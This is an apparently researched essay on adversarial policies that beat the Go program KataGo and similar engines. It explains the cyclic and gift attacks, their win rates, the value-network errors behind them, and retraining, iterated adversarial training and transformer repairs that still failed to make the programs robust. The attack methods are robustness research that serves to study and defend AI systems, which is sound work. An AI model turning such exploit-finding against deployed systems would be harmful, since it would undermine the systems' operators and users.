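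About halfway through training, the adversary switched to attacking cyclic groups. It began to win consistently against stronger search only near the end of training, when it was setting its traps several moves before the capture. Meanwhile, it became worse at beating one of the earliest and weakest snapshots of KataGo, which made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do. Some of those moves happened to save the group.

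### How the cyclic attack works

The team's Go expert analysed a typical game, in which the adversary played White against the defended KataGo with 1,600 visits per move.

1. White opens with weak moves. Before move 10, KataGo already puts its own chance of winning above 90%.
2. At move 20, White starts a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards, the group is dead. Elsewhere, White stays close to the edge and leaves the centre to KataGo.
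3. KataGo surrounds the small group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
4. From move 74, White gradually surrounds the ring from the outside. This takes more than 100 moves.
5. At move 189, White cuts off the ring's last escape. Play continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo has no further chance to save it.

Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found it.

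*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* explains the attack to Go players step by step. The attacker makes a small group with barely enough room to live, lets KataGo surround it, and loosely surrounds KataGo's ring of stones in turn. He then starts filling the ring's liberties. He can usually continue even when KataGo appears to have enough liberties to capture his stones first, because KataGo plays elsewhere. He can also ignore many of KataGo's threats.

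The attacker gives up most of the board to set the trap, so the games are rarely close. The project's page *Cyclic attack* shows ten games against the defended KataGo with 4,096 visits. The attacker won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5.

### Win rates, cost and losses to amateurs

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. The table shows its results against the original KataGo, without the passing rule.

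| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The strategy won all 1,048 games against the defended KataGo without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. It therefore did not depend on any quirk the passing rule had introduced.

The last two rows of the table are less precise because each covers only 50 games. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 69% to 91% at one million visits and 58% to 84% at ten million, so the drop between them could be due to chance. To finish the ten-million-visit games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues also ran 1,024 parts of the search at once, which makes KataGo somewhat weaker for the same number of visits. Even so, ten million visits is far more than anyone would normally use, and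 takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo. The adversary needed less than 2% as many games, but games in the later stages took a lot of computation because KataGo searched for longer. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training computing power, won 94% of its games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits.

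The cyclic adversary plays poorly against people, so its wins over KataGo don't come from general strength at Go. According to the project's page *Human games*, Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points with Black and by 65.5 with White. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both of their games. The cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level. The results therefore form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

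The adversary had one disadvantage in these games, because its search used KataGo's network to predict people's moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary also does badly against some older versions of KataGo.

### What the network gets wrong

For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate then drops sharply, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring, though in some games it swings up and down first. The adversary's estimates are less extreme and change more slowly.

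Wang and colleagues compared pairs of almost identical positions to find out whether the ring itself causes the error. They changed the colour of one or two stones, or moved one stone by a single point, so that the ring was complete in one position and broken in the other. The changes did not affect the best move or which groups were alive or dead. In the two pairs where the ring was doomed, many versions of KataGo evaluated the complete and broken rings very differently.

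They also looked inside the network, which processes a position through about 40 layers. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, completing the ring changed a few channels across the whole board. Earlier layers showed no comparable change. Changing a stone when the ring was already broken did not have this effect.

The same channels stood out when they compared KataGo with a later version whose training included cyclic positions. This suggests that the channels are involved in the error, but not that it starts there. The two versions began to differ clearly around layer 21, so layer 26 may only show the result of an earlier mistake.

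David Wu, who created KataGo, theorizes that the mistake comes from counting the same liberties more than once. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long chain, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone. In a line of stones with two liberties, the total would grow to two and stop at the end of the line. A ring has no end, so the total could go round again and count the same two liberties as four, then as six. The ring would then look much safer than it is.

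To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Wu thinks training did little to teach it this, because large rings that are not already safe probably occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. Small rings, such as the stones around an eye, are common and cause no trouble.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* doubts that this explanation is complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied in the comments that those problems contain no large ring. When he edited positions so that the surrounding stones no longer joined up, the error disappeared, even though the inner group was still surrounded. This is good evidence that the ring matters, but it does not show that KataGo counts liberties the way he describes. Wu was a little over 70% confident in the general explanation. The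 project's page *Vision transformer* reports that a different type of network was also vulnerable, so convolution is unlikely to be the only cause.

### Depth, selection or evaluation

The paired positions show that the error is in the evaluation. KataGo's network evaluated them without any search, so the difference cannot come from a search that neglected a reply or stopped too early.

The games also suggest that KataGo did more than overlook the adversary's decisive move. KataGo searched again on every turn, so if that had been its only mistake, its estimate of its chance of winning should have fallen soon after the adversary played the move. The estimate stayed high through most of the winning line.

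Search depth still matters, because a search that reaches the capture doesn't need the network to judge whether the ring is safe. Wang and colleagues tested this on ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits. Their Go expert found the last position in each game where KataGo could still have won, and the researchers searched that position again with more visits.

| Visits | Positions where KataGo's first choice was a winning move |
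|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

These games came from an older adversary that had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits. The final adversary set deeper traps. Wang and colleagues compared 25 of the older adversary's wins with 25 wins by the final one against KataGo at ten million visits. On average, KataGo's last chance to win came 6.4 moves before the capture in the older adversary's games and 8.4 moves before it in the final adversary's. They also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and had it search them with a billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

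A search with a billion visits can miss a capture some eight moves away. The attacker makes about four of those moves, and the first three barely change the value network's estimate, which still rates the ring as safe. The search therefore has little basis for favoring them over other moves. If it divided its visits equally among 200 legal moves at each of the attacker's four turns, only one visit in 1.6 billion would follow the whole line, even if KataGo's replies were fixed. The policy network narrows the choice, but it was trained to match searches that relied on the same wrong estimates, so it may well give a low prior both to the attacking moves and to the move that would save the ring.

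KataGo can also delay the capture with threats that the adversary must answer, as in Berliner's examples of the horizon effect.

The evaluation error therefore probably leads the search to neglect the decisive line as well. Wang and colleagues report which move KataGo chose at each budget, but not how it divided its visits, so they do not show how much this neglect contributed to the mistakes. Some of the mistakes at 1,600 visits could count as depth failures, since tripling the search corrected two of them. The mistakes in the five positions where KataGo still erred after a billion visits are much better described as evaluation failures.

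### What search does achieve

The adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, which shows that search helps. KataGo won 2.7% of its games at 4,096 visits and 28% at ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many. The ten positions above are better evidence that search corrects KataGo's own mistakes, because the adversary is not involved in that test.

The win rates probably overstate how much search protects KataGo, because more search also makes its replies harder for the adversary to predict. KataGo won nine of the 50 games at one million visits. In five of those nine, the adversary had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. When Wang and colleagues had the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well as its policy, it found the right move in all five positions. Ten simulated visits were enough in two of them, while one needed 100,000.

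They also examined ten games that the adversary had lost to the defended KataGo at 1,600 visits. In all ten, KataGo had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary missed a chance to capture it. In the other six, KataGo broke out, but mostly with moves that a player far ahead might make anyway to finish the game safely, so it may not have recognised that the ring was in danger.

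### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary against two other open-source Go programs without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. In two of its wins over Leela Zero, the adversary ended up with every point on the board, going by the scores on the project's *Transfer* page.

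These win rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict the other programs' replies. Wang points out that winning 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would be enough for a place in the top 250. A novice-level program should never beat opponents this strong, so even a few wins suggest that these opponents share KataGo's weakness.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, provided stronger evidence. He learned the attack by studying the adversary's games, then used it without computer help. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. On a public Go server, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo run by someone else and then the strongest program available there. In the game he lost, he still captured the ring, but the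 program had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine could not see the programs' priors or predict their replies exactly, so the attack does not depend on a fixed sequence of moves. In his game against KataGo, he had set up the inner group by move 36. By move 95, he had created a position in which closing the ring was KataGo's best move. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and by move 210 it could no longer escape and KataGo resigned. He followed the same plan against Leela Zero with different moves. The attack's flexibility also makes a selection failure less likely as the main cause, because a program that had only overlooked one unlikely move would usually be safe once the position changed.

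Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it head starts of three, five and nine stones. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had needed a two-stone head start to win his match against KataGo. In the nine-stone game, the program's extra stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the beginning, and he left many gaps in the stones he placed around the program's ring. The program could easily have made the ring safe or captured some of those stones, but it did neither and resigned after losing the ring.

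## Whether retraining or a different network removes the weakness

KataGo loses to the cyclic attack mainly because its value network misjudges rings, so the natural repairs are to retrain the network on the positions it gets wrong or to replace it with one of a different design. Wu had tried retraining to fix another of KataGo's weaknesses three years before the cyclic attack appeared, and it worked fairly well.

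### Training on one hard problem

Wu chose the 120th problem in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. The board is partly filled, Black is to move, and the task is to find the final score under best play by both sides. Huge groups race to capture one another with no liberty to spare, and some early choices take effect only a hundred moves later. People have written books about the problem without settling the answer.

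In a 2019 account on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street, Wu explains that the shapes are so unusual that Go programs missed many of the key moves in their search. He adds that the fights are so exact that the general knowledge in the programs' networks was little help, so their evaluations were wrong too.

Wu trained KataGo's strongest network for one more week on 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the self-play games started from the problem or a continuation of it, and the rest were ordinary games, included to preserve KataGo's general strength. One in six of the problem games began from the original position. The others began further along, in positions from human solutions and from lines that KataGo had come to prefer. Wu did not supply the moves that people thought best. He adjusted White's compensation so that each game was about even by KataGo's own estimate, so a one-point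 error could lose the game.

By the end of the week, KataGo had found most of the surprising moves people had discovered, though one of the strangest appeared only in the last few days. It also produced three new moves in the main line. In the best human solution Black won by 3 points, but in KataGo's new line White won by 1 or 2. Wu did not claim a full solution. KataGo's estimates were still far off in a few lines, and in some it needed tens of thousands of visits to reach what seemed the right move.

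The experiment is good evidence that a network like KataGo's can learn specific, unusual fights if it trains on enough examples of them. But Wu tested KataGo on the problem it had trained on, and nobody was looking for altered versions that it would still get wrong. It is also unclear whether DeepMind's reported fix for Lee Sedol's move 78 would work on altered versions of that position.

### Repairs tested against new attackers

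Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) removed that doubt in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries after each repair. They tested three repairs: training on cyclic positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network.

The results were judged by three standards. A program is human-robust if an ordinary player who took over at some point in a game could not consistently do much better. Its training-compute robustness is the least computing power needed to train an opponent that beats it in a given share of games while searching no more than it does. Its inference-compute robustness is how quickly its results improve as it searches more.

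An experiment can give only an upper limit on the second measure, because an attack that needs less computation may exist. Repeating a program's whole training produces an equal opponent, which wins half the games, so winning half never requires more than 100% of the computation used to train the program.

The table gives the main results, all for adversaries that used 600 visits per move. The last column compares an adversary's total training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with the total training of the program it attacked.

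| Program attacked | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, cyclic positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023, cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
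| KataGo, December 2023, cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Atari cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
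| KataGo after nine rounds | Atari cyclic | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Stalling cyclic | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Stalling cyclic | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |
| Transformer | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5% | 393% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues had estimated that training the original attack took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The newer estimate is lower partly because it accounts for the larger searches KataGo used later in its training.

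### Starting self-play from cyclic positions

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's self-play games from handwritten positions based on the cyclic attack. The share was 0.08% at first and grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other configurations. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless retrained that adversary until it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. By December 2023, KataGo had trained more than three times as much on cyclic positions, but Tseng and colleagues still found an attack that beat it in 65% of games at the same number of visits.

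This new adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original had varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the extra training left fewer attacks that worked, so the adversary had to be more precise. Kellin Pelrine, the strong amateur who had copied the first attack by hand, needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December network at 512 visits. In the game he won, his last threat to the ring was also a natural move for cutting off other stones, which may have kept the search from following the danger to the ring.

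In February 2024 Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary that had won 65% of games at 4,096 visits was winning 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which made a larger ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They started from an existing cyclic adversary, and the additional training took about 0.7% of the computing power used to train the May 2024 network. The new adversary's win rate was still rising when they stopped training it.

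At least part of the rise from 27% to 56% at 65,536 visits comes from a better attack, so the rise does not mean that KataGo became easier to beat between December and May. The larger-ring attack also did better than its predecessor against the December network, winning 35% at the same number of visits. Pelrine found the larger-ring attack easier to copy as well, and on his third attempt he beat the December network at 4,096 visits.

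### The gift attack

One adversary started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings. It found a different weakness in the December 2023 network. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule then prevents it from taking one back.

Suppose KataGo has a single stone in a small gap in the adversary's formation. It adds a second stone beside the first, and the adversary captures both by placing one stone. KataGo would normally capture that stone in return, but this would restore the board to its position before KataGo added the second stone, and the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The adversary uses the extra turn to give a dead group its second eye, and the group lives.

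KataGo was playing under positional superko, which forbids any repetition of the board. Situational superko forbids a repetition only if the same player is to move. It would allow the recapture here, because KataGo is to move before the gift and the adversary is to move after the recapture.

The project's page *Positional adversarial training* follows one of these games. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when losing them was still harmless, and did so several more times. At move 263, the adversary made one eye for a group at the top of the board that should have died. KataGo's offer at move 344 let that group make a second eye, and a similar offer at move 366 saved another group on the left and decided the game.

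In the forum discussion *Beyond the Board*, one reader suggested that KataGo was losing because of something like the horizon effect. Wu disagreed, describing instead a blind spot of two or three moves in both the policy and value outputs. The choice of superko rule almost never affects the best move, and similar shapes occur in ordinary games where the recapture is legal because the moves came in a different order. When Wu changed the superko rule in the gift positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. His best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless and did not learn the rare exception.

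The network had the necessary information, because its input marks the moves that superko forbids. Even if the recapture had been legal, the gift would have gained KataGo nothing.

Search corrects this mistake more easily than the cyclic one because the damage comes sooner. The attack's win rate was 91% at 512 visits but fell sharply above about 1,000. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December network already plays better than any human at 64 visits, so 512 is not unreasonably few. Pelrine copied the attack successfully when KataGo used one visit per move but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512. He and his colleagues think the attack is hard to arrange because KataGo must search the area enough to choose the gift but not enough to see the result. After Wu added gift positions to the training, the adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

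### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Training on handwritten positions can only cover attacks that someone has already described, so Tseng and colleagues tried a method that finds attacks automatically. They began with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo until it could beat the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. They repeated this nine times.

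During the defence phase, 18% of KataGo's games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. Each version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained on at 256 visits. But it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary played weakly overall.

Training KataGo against one variant of the attack did not reliably protect it against the next. The ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The attacks in all nine rounds used rings and differed mainly in size, position and the stones inside. One used a large inner group, others left single stones that the two sides could keep recapturing, and the ninth built a small diamond. A person who knows how to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, usually by capturing the inner group in time.

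Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries against the final KataGo without using the intermediate versions. One leaves many of its stones in atari and gets KataGo to build a ring containing bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap, and it is normally safe because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner connects through the other. Near the end of the game, the adversary threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects it, which uses up a liberty the ring needs, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have prevented this by capturing one of the stones in atari.

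The other adversary passes on its first few turns. According to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, nobody knows whether this matters. Passing may create positions that are unfamiliar to the network, or it may just suit the adversary's style.

Both of these attacks won more than 80% of games at 512 visits but 5% or fewer at 4,096. This is a real improvement over the 2022 KataGo, which lost almost every game to the original attack at 4,096 visits. But the ninth adversary's results show that effective attacks at high visits still exist, so the failure of these two may only mean that their training got stuck. The original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved. (A GPU-day here is one day's work by a V100 graphics processor.)

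The nine rounds were also a weaker test of repeated training than their number suggests. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the new adversary did poorly once KataGo used 16 visits or more, so its games were of little use for training the next defence. Finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 spent on defending against them. Tseng and colleagues stopped when they ran out of computing power.

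Retraining also made KataGo somewhat weaker. When both versions used 4,096 visits, the final one lost 66% of its games to the one the experiment started from.

### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

The third repair used a vision transformer to test Wu's theory that convolution leads KataGo to count a ring's liberties more than once. The transformer divides the board into patches of two points by two. Each layer can combine information from any of the patches, so the network does not have to pass a count from neighbour to neighbour.

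Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer vision transformer entirely on self-play games. They estimate that it plays at about the level of the strongest human professionals when it uses 32,768 visits per move. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against one at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that number of visits and found this attack the easiest of those he tried.

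The compute figures for these attacks look high only because the transformer had little training, about 563 GPU-days. Retraining the cyclic adversary took 409 GPU-days, 73% as much. The result is therefore better evidence of whether a transformer is vulnerable than of how much compute it would take to attack a fully trained one.

To test whether the ring caused the error, the researchers built a position on an 11 by 11 board in which Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White dropped to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits, it also evaluated the intact ring correctly, giving White a 6.5% chance.

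The error therefore does not require convolution. Wu's account of double counting could still be right for KataGo, and a transformer could learn a similar faulty procedure in a different way. The transformer's 16 layers might be too few to follow a large ring, although the 11 by 11 example makes this explanation less likely, since following a ring should be easier on a small board. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the error. They also cite a study in which a network combining convolution with transformer layers was more robust on a set of cyclic positions, though still vulnerable.

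### What self-play fails to teach

If different networks make the same error, their shared training may be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself may never face positions that test how it evaluates rings.

The transformer's training history fits this explanation. Its vulnerability to the cyclic attack appeared early and showed no sign of decreasing as self-play made the program stronger. A small convolutional network trained in the same way showed the same pattern, although it became vulnerable at a lower playing strength.

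Wu puts more weight on how the networks generalise. Fights between large groups vary widely with the size of each eye, the number of liberties and whether other groups are racing to capture one another. Ordinary self-play explores these fights fairly well, but what the network learns from them does not carry over well enough to rings. Self-play also produces too few rings for the network to learn their many variations separately.

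On this view, the shape an adversary settles on is largely accidental. Once it finds one that works, it gains little by trying others, so training KataGo against it corrects only a small part of the problem. Over nine rounds of training, nearly a fifth of KataGo's games were against cyclic adversaries, but most of the rings it saw resembled one another, which would explain why it still lost to new variants.

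The evidence does not show whether self-play or something else causes the weakness, because the strong programs that have it all use both self-play and deep neural networks. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether the shared cause is AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general. A useful comparison would be an equally strong program trained mostly against varied opponents.

### Populations of opponents

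Population methods provide that variety by training a program against many strategies instead of only its current version. One such method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a growing list of strategies. It plays them against one another, calculates an equilibrium for the game of choosing a strategy from the list, trains a new strategy to beat the resulting mixture, and adds the new strategy to the list. If a cyclic attack got onto the list, later strategies would have to deal with it.

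Tseng and colleagues call population methods promising but did not test them on Go. Their nine-round experiment was a small step in this direction, because KataGo's training data included its games against all earlier adversaries. KataGo remained good at beating those adversaries but still lost to new ones, so a useful population would need much more variety.

That variety could take a lot of compute. The nine attacks took an average of about 570 GPU-days each, so a hundred would take about 57,000, more than the 41,500 used to train KataGo's May 2024 network. Population training also left weaknesses in AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II. It trained against a league of opponents and reached the top human rank, but Wu wrote in 2019 that blind spots had kept it from becoming clearly superhuman.

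Attacks that take less compute would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a fixed program plays badly and doesn't require training an adversary. It searches for many different failures at once, which could address the lack of variety in Tseng and colleagues' attacks. The same work describes MAESTRO, which trains a program on chosen combinations of opponent and environment, because an opponent may be dangerous only in certain settings. Neither method has an established record in Go.

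### Training that aims for an equilibrium

Other methods aim directly for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the kind of self-play used by the poker program Libratus, records how much better each alternative action would have done, which is called its regret, and shifts towards the actions with higher regret. The basic version has to store regrets for every decision point, which is impossible in Go.

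DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, uses a neural network to approximate an equilibrium. Stratego is harder than Go in some ways, since players cannot see each other's pieces and the game tree is 10^175 times larger. DeepNash's success shows that equilibrium methods can work at this scale. But strong results against people do not measure exploitability, since KataGo also has such results and is still exploitable.

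Equilibrium methods are most obviously useful when self-play keeps cycling between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo's problem with rings is at least partly a failure to generalise, and an equilibrium method that relies on a neural network could have the same problem in positions that rarely come up in training. Only an experiment could show whether such a method would reach more of those positions.

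### More varied starting positions

A simpler remedy is to start more self-play games from unusual positions. Random starting positions removed the largest value errors in tic-tac-toe, and Wu's work on the *Igo Hatsuyoron* problem shows that a Go program can learn difficult tactics from chosen positions.

KataGo's ordinary training already uses this method. About 14% of its self-play games start from positions that self-play seldom reaches, including positions from a complicated corner sequence called the flying dagger, which early versions misplayed. Tseng and colleagues did not have these positions when they trained their transformer, and it fell behind in the flying dagger in the one game it lost to a professional. The professional agreed to avoid the sequence in a rematch, and the transformer won, according to the project's page *Vision transformer*. Two games are only suggestive, but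 they fit KataGo's history with the sequence.

Wu's project also tried broader retraining on 9 by 9 boards. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* trained for several months on games from many different positions, including large sets of positions that the main networks had badly misjudged, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*. It became much stronger than the main networks on 9 by 9 boards but could no longer judge other board sizes accurately.

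It also still made mistakes. The project used it to build a large collection of analysed 9 by 9 openings. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that deeper analysis left most of the drawn lines unchanged but sharply altered the estimates for some side variations. A full-size board has far more positions to cover, and someone still has to choose which to include. Random positions would contain few of the large, nearly captured rings that matter here, and people can write suitable positions by hand only if they already know about the weakness.

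### Learning during the game

Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the program change while an attacker is learning to beat it. Their adversaries could play the same frozen network repeatedly. A program that updated itself after losing would make the attacker start over more often.

KataGo's release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), describe an optional feature from October 2025 that does something similar during analysis. If a user explores a line and the search finds a good move it had missed, KataGo stores the result, so the search is much more likely to find that move when the user returns to an earlier position. This helps people review games, but in a match the opponent may reveal the decisive move only when it is too late to go back.

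### Newer KataGo networks

There appears to be no published adversarial test of any KataGo network released after May 2024. The network tested from that month was not the strongest available, because the KataGo project had begun releasing a larger design that Tseng and colleagues' attack software did not support.

KataGo has since added experimental support for training transformers, according to its May 2026 release notes, and in September its training site reported that this training was going well. AI Sensei, which sells analysis with the new networks, says in *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they misread complicated fights less often, but this claim concerns ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues' smaller transformer was vulnerable, so the change of design alone is a poor reason to assume that the new networks are safe. Longer training or better data may still have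 improved them, but finding out would require training a new adversary against them.

### From Go to other AI systems

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust AI system. The best Go programs already play far better than people, while many other AI systems still struggle to match human performance. An attacker can only make legal moves. And because Go is zero-sum, defending against the strongest opponent does not conflict in principle with playing well. They conclude that if simple repairs fail even in Go, making AI systems reliable in more open-ended settings will probably be harder.

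None of the repaired programs was robust by the standards used to test them. An amateur could consistently avoid the mistakes that lost the games, and the attacks on the KataGo networks used at most 26% of the computing power that went into the programs they beat. To start winning against the strongest adversaries, KataGo also needed a larger increase in search than it would have needed to beat a copy of itself with a fixed search budget.

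The inference to other systems depends on Go being a favourable case, and there are reasons to doubt this. A player has a few hundred legal moves at each turn, but over a hundred turns these give an attacker an enormous choice of positions to aim for. The safety of a large group can depend on a single liberty, and losing the group can turn a winning position into a lost one. In many other tasks, an isolated misjudgement does much less harm. A program trained by self-play also learns almost nothing from people, so it may lack simple ideas that a system trained on human data would pick up.

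The attackers also had unlimited access to a KataGo network that never changed. The operator of another AI system might limit access, notice repeated attacks or update the system after the first failure.

Tseng and colleagues point out that image classifiers and language models also fail badly when someone chooses their inputs to cause errors, so the problem is probably not peculiar to Go. It is still unclear whether it is easier or harder to fix in Go than in other fields. Tseng and colleagues recommend testing robustness in those fields as AI systems there begin to surpass people, which would allow a direct comparison.
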